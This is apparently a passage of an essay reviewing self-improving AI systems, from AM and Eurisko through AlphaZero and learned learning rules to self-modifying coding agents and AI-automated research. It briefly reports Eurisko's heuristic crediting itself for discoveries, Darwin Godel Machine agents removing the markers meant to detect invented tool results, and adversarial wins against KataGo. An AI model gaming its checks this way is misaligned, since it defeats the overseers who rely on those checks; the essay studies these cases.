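An artificial system that started simple and became a general-purpose learner would prove the middle claim without any comparison with biology. Nobody has clearly built one, but researchers have built many systems that improved a lot from a simple start in narrower ways. How much these systems support any of the three claims depends on what people gave them and where their improvement stopped.

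### AM and Eurisko

Douglas Lenat built AM in 1976 to see whether a program could make mathematical discoveries. He gave it about 100 concepts from elementary set theory and 250 heuristics, which are rules of thumb for inventing new concepts and judging how interesting they are. He reported in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (1977) that AM rediscovered hundreds of common ideas in one hour, including the natural numbers and arithmetic.

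*Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) describes how some of this worked. One heuristic said that if some but not all examples of one concept are also examples of another, the overlap should become a new concept. AM found that some factorisations of numbers were pairs, made these a concept, and looked at which numbers they came from, which led it to the prime numbers. When AM later tried adding primes together, it found that the results covered the even numbers, which led it to Goldbach's conjecture, a famous unproved claim.

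AM then stopped making good discoveries. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat explained that AM had really been exploring short Lisp programs. For example, it stored "a set whose members are all sets" as two lines of code, and replacing "set" with "list" gave "a list whose members are all lists", which also makes sense. Lisp suits mathematics so well that many such changes produced something useful. As AM built on its own discoveries, the definitions grew to half a page, and the same kinds of changes rarely produced anything good. AM needed new heuristics for the fields it had reached, but it could invent only concepts.

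Haase also found that the heuristic that took AM from sets to numbers could recognise only a few built-in patterns in lists. Its results didn't contain those patterns, so it couldn't work on its own output, and AM used it only once. It also took a person, Lenat, to recognise the results as numbers and name them. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown themselves asked where the meaning in such discoveries lies. Both explanations for AM's failure are plausible, but Tom Dietterich complained in 1987 that nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to test such explanations.

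Lenat's next program, Eurisko, applied heuristics to other heuristics. At first the results were almost always useless, because a single heuristic could contain more than a page of code. Lenat divided the heuristics into many small labelled parts, which shrank the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3, and Eurisko began to find useful new rules.

In 1981 Lenat used Eurisko to enter a tournament in which players designed fleets of spaceships. He added 146 concepts by hand and ran the program for 1,300 hours. Most players brought about 20 huge ships. Eurisko's fleet of 96 smaller ships won, and Eurisko won again in 1982 after the organisers changed the rules. However, Lenat reviewed the results after about every 12 hours of running, deleted bad rules and rewarded good ones. He gave himself 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%.

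Eurisko bears on the strong claim because it could change parts of itself. Its changes to the code that controlled its overall operation always caused bugs. One new heuristic soon had almost the highest possible rating. Lenat eventually found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture. He had to put some of the code where the heuristics couldn't modify it. In elementary mathematics, 500 hours of running produced no powerful new heuristics specific to the subject. So Eurisko improved its own methods, but it depended on a person to redesign its language, check its results and stop its heuristics from getting credit they hadn't earned.

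### What Avida showed about evolving complex functions

Hall thought that genetic programming, which evolves programs through mutation and selection, had the same ceiling as AM and Eurisko. An experiment with digital organisms suggests one reason such a search can stall.

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida, a virtual world in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. The researchers wrote the first program by hand, with 15 instructions that did the copying and 35 that did nothing. They also chose nine logical operations to reward with extra speed. The easiest operations doubled a program's speed, and the hardest, called EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two 32-bit strings and marks every position where they match.

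After about 16,000 generations, 23 out of 50 populations had evolved EQU. In the population studied most closely, the first program to perform it had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them destroyed the ability. Most of this machinery had evolved to perform simpler operations. Some mutations along the way were harmful. One cut a program's fitness by more than half, but the next mutation produced EQU, and wouldn't have done so without the harmful one.

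The researchers then ran 50 populations in which only EQU earned a reward. None evolved it, although they tested about 76% more programs on average. When the researchers removed the rewards for only one or two of the simpler operations, 34% of populations still evolved EQU. Rewards for some simpler operations were therefore necessary, but no particular operation had to be rewarded. This fits Valiant's theory, in which selection can't reach a goal if partial solutions bring no advantage.

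Avida supports the idea that an outer loop can build complex abilities that nobody designed. But the researchers supplied the first self-copying program and the rewards, and a program that could perform all nine operations could gain little more except by becoming more efficient. None of the programs learned during its lifetime, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether such a search would produce a general-purpose learner.

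### Self-copying programs from random code

Avida left open whether self-copying could begin without a hand-written ancestor. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, tested this with a "soup" of 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes. They used a very simple programming language in which only 10 of the 256 possible bytes are instructions. Two of those instructions copy a byte from one place to another. The experiment repeats these steps:

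1. Pick two programs at random and join them end to end.
2. Run the result as one program, which can overwrite any part of itself.
3. Cut it in half and return both halves to the soup.

The experiment doesn't reward copying, but a program that writes itself over its partner leaves two copies of itself, so it tends to spread. Self-copiers took over the soup in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds. Takeovers were about as common when the researchers turned off random mutations. When they stopped the runs after 128 rounds, self-copiers had taken over in only 3 out of 1,000, so few soups can have contained a successful self-copier from the start. The researchers concluded that self-copiers arise mainly because programs modify themselves and each other.

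Two years later, a team that included some of the same researchers cast doubt on this. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, had a test that could detect a self-copier as soon as it appeared, instead of waiting for it to take over. They compared the soup with simply generating programs at random:

| Source of the programs | Average number tested before the first self-copier |
|---|---|
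| The soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes | 29 million |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, but with the number 64 also common | 94,000 |

The number 64 helps because each program is 64 bytes long, so a program can use that number to point the copying instruction at the start of the other program. The soup needed about 53 times as many programs as random guessing did with this hint and the right mix of bytes. Making small random changes to existing programs was also faster than the soup if the changes used the same mix of bytes. Interaction still mattered after a self-copier appeared, because a self-copier can't spread without other programs to overwrite.

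The starting language also matters a lot. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried a language with a single instruction, SUBLEQ, in which the shortest self-copier they could write took 60 bytes. No self-copiers appeared, even after billions of program runs. They then designed a variant that allowed a 25-byte self-copier, and still none appeared. If all 25 bytes had to be right, a random guess would have about a one in 10^60 chance of producing them.

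These experiments show that natural selection can start by itself in a computer, given a suitable programming language. In some versions, better self-copiers later replaced the first ones. But the programs became good only at copying themselves and competing for space, and nothing like a learner emerged. The results are therefore evidence about the first stage of an outer loop, but they barely change how likely the middle claim is to be true.

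### What AlphaZero learned from rules alone

AlphaZero did learn. David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind gave it the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but no human games or advice on strategy. For each game, they started a neural network with random connections and trained it as follows:

1. Given a position, the network estimates how promising each move is, p, and who will win, v.
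2. A search program uses these estimates to explore possible continuations, and produces better move probabilities, π.
3. AlphaZero plays both sides until the game ends. The result, z, is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. The network changes its connections to reduce (z − v)² − Σ π log p.

The first part of the formula trains the network to predict results, and the second trains it to imitate the search's choice of moves. Because the search looks ahead, it usually chooses better moves than the network does without searching. Once the network has learned to imitate those choices, the next search starts from better estimates and can improve on them again.

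AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the best chess programs at the time, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In a 1,000-game match, AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest.

AlphaZero is strong evidence that a simple seed can reach superhuman ability by learning, but only in a small world with exact rules. The researchers had to train a separate network for each game, and a network that mastered chess couldn't play Go. They also designed the network, the search and the learning rule, none of which AlphaZero could change. AlphaZero therefore supports the middle claim within one game at a time, and doesn't bear directly on the strong claim.

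Playing against itself can also leave a program with serious weaknesses. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues began publishing attacks on KataGo, a superhuman Go program trained in a similar way. Their attacking program eventually won more than 97% of its games by creating positions in which KataGo made blunders that a decent human player would avoid. Such positions were presumably rare in the games KataGo played against itself.

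### Machines that discover learning rules

People chose AlphaZero's learning rule. Esteban Real and colleagues at Google tried to remove this advantage in *AutoML-Zero* (2020). They evolved programs with three parts, which set up a memory, made a prediction and learned from the answer. All three parts started empty, and the search could fill them with operations chosen from about 65 basic mathematical ones, such as multiplying two numbers. In each step, the search picked a few programs at random, copied the best of them with a mutation and deleted the oldest program in the population.

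The search rediscovered small neural networks trained by backpropagation, along with some refinements that researchers already used, such as adding noise to the input. The best program reached 84.1% accuracy at telling apart two categories of small photographs, compared with 82.2% for a simple hand-designed network, but far better hand-designed networks already existed in 2020. Even on trivial tasks, as few as one program in 10^12 might be any good. The experiment shows that a search can find a learning rule from very little, although people chose the three-part structure, the operations and the tasks.

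Five years later, a machine-discovered rule did better than the hand-designed ones. Junhyuk Oh, David Silver and colleagues at Google DeepMind published it in *Nature* as *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025). Normally, researchers decide what a reinforcement learner should predict, such as its future rewards, and how it should correct its mistakes. Oh and colleagues left much of this to a second neural network, the meta-network:

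1. Many learners play different games. Each chooses actions and also outputs some numbers that have no fixed meaning.
2. The meta-network looks at what the learners did, what they output and what rewards followed. It then sets targets for their future actions and outputs.
3. The learners change their connections to get closer to the targets.
4. The researchers' program works out which changes to the meta-network would have led the learners to earn more reward, and makes those changes.

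The meta-network therefore becomes the learning rule. The researchers trained one version on 57 Atari video games. Its learners' average score, excluding the best and worst quarters of the results, was about 14 times a human player's, on a scale where random play scores zero. This was better than any published hand-designed rule, including MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero. The rule also beat the existing methods on ProcGen, a set of 16 games not used in its discovery. A version trained on 103 games and other environments did better still on several new tests.

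People still designed a lot of this system. They chose the networks, the games, the rewards and two of the things that each learner predicts. They also trained the meta-network with a hand-designed reinforcement learning rule. They didn't then replace that rule with the discovered one to search for a better rule, so the experiment improved the inner loop once but didn't show the repeated improvement that the strong claim requires.

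Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, had proposed a much more ambitious version in 2019. He noted that most AI researchers try to discover the building blocks of intelligence by hand and hope that somebody will later fit them together. He suggested building AI-generating algorithms instead, which would search for three things at once:

- network architectures;
- learning rules;
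- environments that teach useful skills.

Clune cited evolution on Earth as evidence that his proposal can work. It is probably the closest to a practical test of the middle claim, because the designers would supply only a search, which would find both the seed and the world for the seed to learn in.

Rui Wang, Clune and colleagues tested the third idea in 2019 with POET, a program that generates obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers by changing old courses. It moves a walker to a different course if the walker does better there. Some walkers learned to cross courses that walkers trained only on those courses could not. But the courses contained only a few types of obstacle, such as gaps and stumps, so walkers could learn only a limited range of skills. Nobody has combined all three searches to produce a general-purpose learner, and doing so might take nearly as much computation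 as rerunning evolution.

### Language models that set their own problems

Most recent work on self-improvement avoids that cost by starting with a pretrained language model. These models can do useful work in so many fields that they are the best evidence so far for the weak claim, but they are poor evidence for the middle claim because they rely on human text.

*Absolute Zero* (Andrew Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes extra training for a language model that used no tasks written by people and began with a single trivial program. The "zero" refers only to those tasks, because the model was one of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which had already trained on as many as 18 trillion tokens. As proposer, the model invented small programming puzzles, each made of a program, an input and an output. As solver, it saw part of a puzzle and had to work out the rest, and a computer ran the code to check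 the answer.

If the solver gets a puzzle right in a fraction *s* of its attempts, the proposer's reward is:

reward = 1 − *s*, or 0 if *s* = 0

A puzzle that the solver always or never gets right earns the proposer no reward, while one that it solves a quarter of the time earns 0.75. The proposer therefore learns to set puzzles that are hard but possible, and must make them harder as the solver improves.

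A version with 7 billion connections improved from 56.6% to 61.6% on programming tests. It also improved from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics tests, although it had practised only programming. Its average gain across both kinds of test was 10.2 percentage points. A smaller Qwen model gained 5.7 points and a larger one gained 13.2, but a model from Meta's Llama family gained only 3.2.

The training may partly have brought out skills that the models already had. In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues gave a Qwen mathematics model rewards at random. Its score on one test still rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 when correct answers were rewarded. Models from other families gained little or nothing from random rewards. Yang Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made models more likely to succeed on the first try, but that the original models solved at least as many problems when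 they had many tries. *Absolute Zero* therefore shows that a capable model can improve without new human tasks, but not how far it could go beyond its pretraining.

### Why self-training needs a reliable check

A model that trains on its own answers needs some way to tell the good ones from the bad. Suppose it is right with probability *p*, and a check accepts a fraction *a* of its right answers and *b* of its wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is:

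*pa* / [*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*]

| Model's answers that are right | Check accepts | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 99% of right answers, 1% of wrong ones | 98% |
| 30% | 60% of right answers, 40% of wrong ones | 39% |
| 1% | 99% of right answers, 1% of wrong ones | 50% |

If *a* and *b* are equal, the check adds nothing, and the model trains on the same mix of right and wrong answers that it produced. The last row shows that harder problems need a better check, because when almost all of a model's answers are wrong, even a 1% error rate lets through as many wrong answers as right ones.

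In chess, programming and formal mathematics, a computer can check a model's answers by applying the rules, running the code or verifying the proof. Where no such check is available, some researchers treat a model's most common answer as correct. In *R-Zero* (2025), Chengsong Huang and colleagues used this method to train each model on questions that another copy of it had invented. The models improved, but as the questions got harder, the share of these most common answers that were actually correct fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds. Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues found that if a model was trained on its most common answers for long enough, its performance could suddenly collapse, because it had learned to give the same answer to every question so that its answers always agreed.

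A learner also tends to exploit any mistake in how its performance is checked, as Eurisko's self-crediting heuristic did. Animals have a check that is harder to exploit, because a squirrel that misjudges a branch falls. To develop by itself, an artificial seed would need similar correction from the world it learns in, including on skills whose results take years to judge.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

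Other systems keep the language model fixed and change the program around it. Their inspiration is the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the machine would rewrite its own code only after proving that the rewrite would help it achieve its goals. Such proofs are extremely hard to find for any useful program.

Jenny Zhang, Clune and colleagues replaced proof with testing in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025). They began with a simple coding agent, a language model plus a program that let it read files, edit them and run commands. The agent modified its own program, and the researchers' system tested each new version on programming problems. The system archived every version that still worked, even mediocre ones, because versions built from them might be better.

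After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. On a second test, Polyglot, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and a way to compare several attempted solutions. In a run that always modified the latest version instead of choosing from the archive, the best score on SWE-bench was only 23%.

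The language model never changed, so all the improvement came from agents using it better. The agents couldn't change how the system maintained the archive or chose which agents to modify. They also sometimes cheated. When the researchers rewarded an agent for not inventing the results of tools it hadn't used, one version removed the markers used to detect invented results.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent partly by how well its descendants perform, because an agent that performs well now may not be good at improving itself. Its creators reported that its best agent matched the best human-designed ones on a version of SWE-bench. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a problem. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents share their experience instead of improving separately.

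Hyperagents, also from 2026, is the successor most relevant to the strong claim. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* reports that Hyperagents makes the procedure for modifying agents editable too, and has produced gains in more than one field. The editable procedure removes one of the fixed parts that limited the Darwin Gödel Machine, but the agents still depend on a pretrained model that somebody else supplies. Improving the program around a model might bring diminishing returns, as in Yampolskiy's example of a program that speeds itself up by less each time. To avoid that limit, a system would also have to produce better models.

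### How much AI research AI does now

AI companies are trying to automate AI development. In May 2025, Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, which uses its Gemini models to propose changes to programs and keeps those that score well. By the company's own measurements, it made one important calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%. A Gemini model therefore helped train later ones, though the gain was small and engineers had chosen the problem.

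Anthropic has since reported much more automation. It said its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. In September it announced that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic produced both figures, and used its own models for the ratings behind the second.

Even if the 26% is accurate, it doesn't mean that research is going 26% faster. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people took as long as before to do the rest, the project would take 74% as long, so it would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). The real effect could be smaller if people must check the AI's work, or larger if the AI also helps them with their share or does research nobody would otherwise have had time for.

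OpenAI similarly announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it now had an automated research intern, meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities and direct the work. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

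There has been little independent testing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. An OpenAI model tested on one of the questions had a similar outcome. These are only two cases, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since then. Still, the results suggest that agents can be good at carrying out research before they are good at judging whether the result is worth publishing. That judgement is also a kind of check that a system designing its own successors would need to make reliably.

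If AI systems start to design better successors without human help, the strong claim will become much more plausible, though no finite series of improvements could show that improvement has no limit. The middle claim would gain less support, because these systems all start from models trained on human text. To find out whether an artificial seed could do what humanity did, researchers would need a system that becomes a general-purpose learner without that text.
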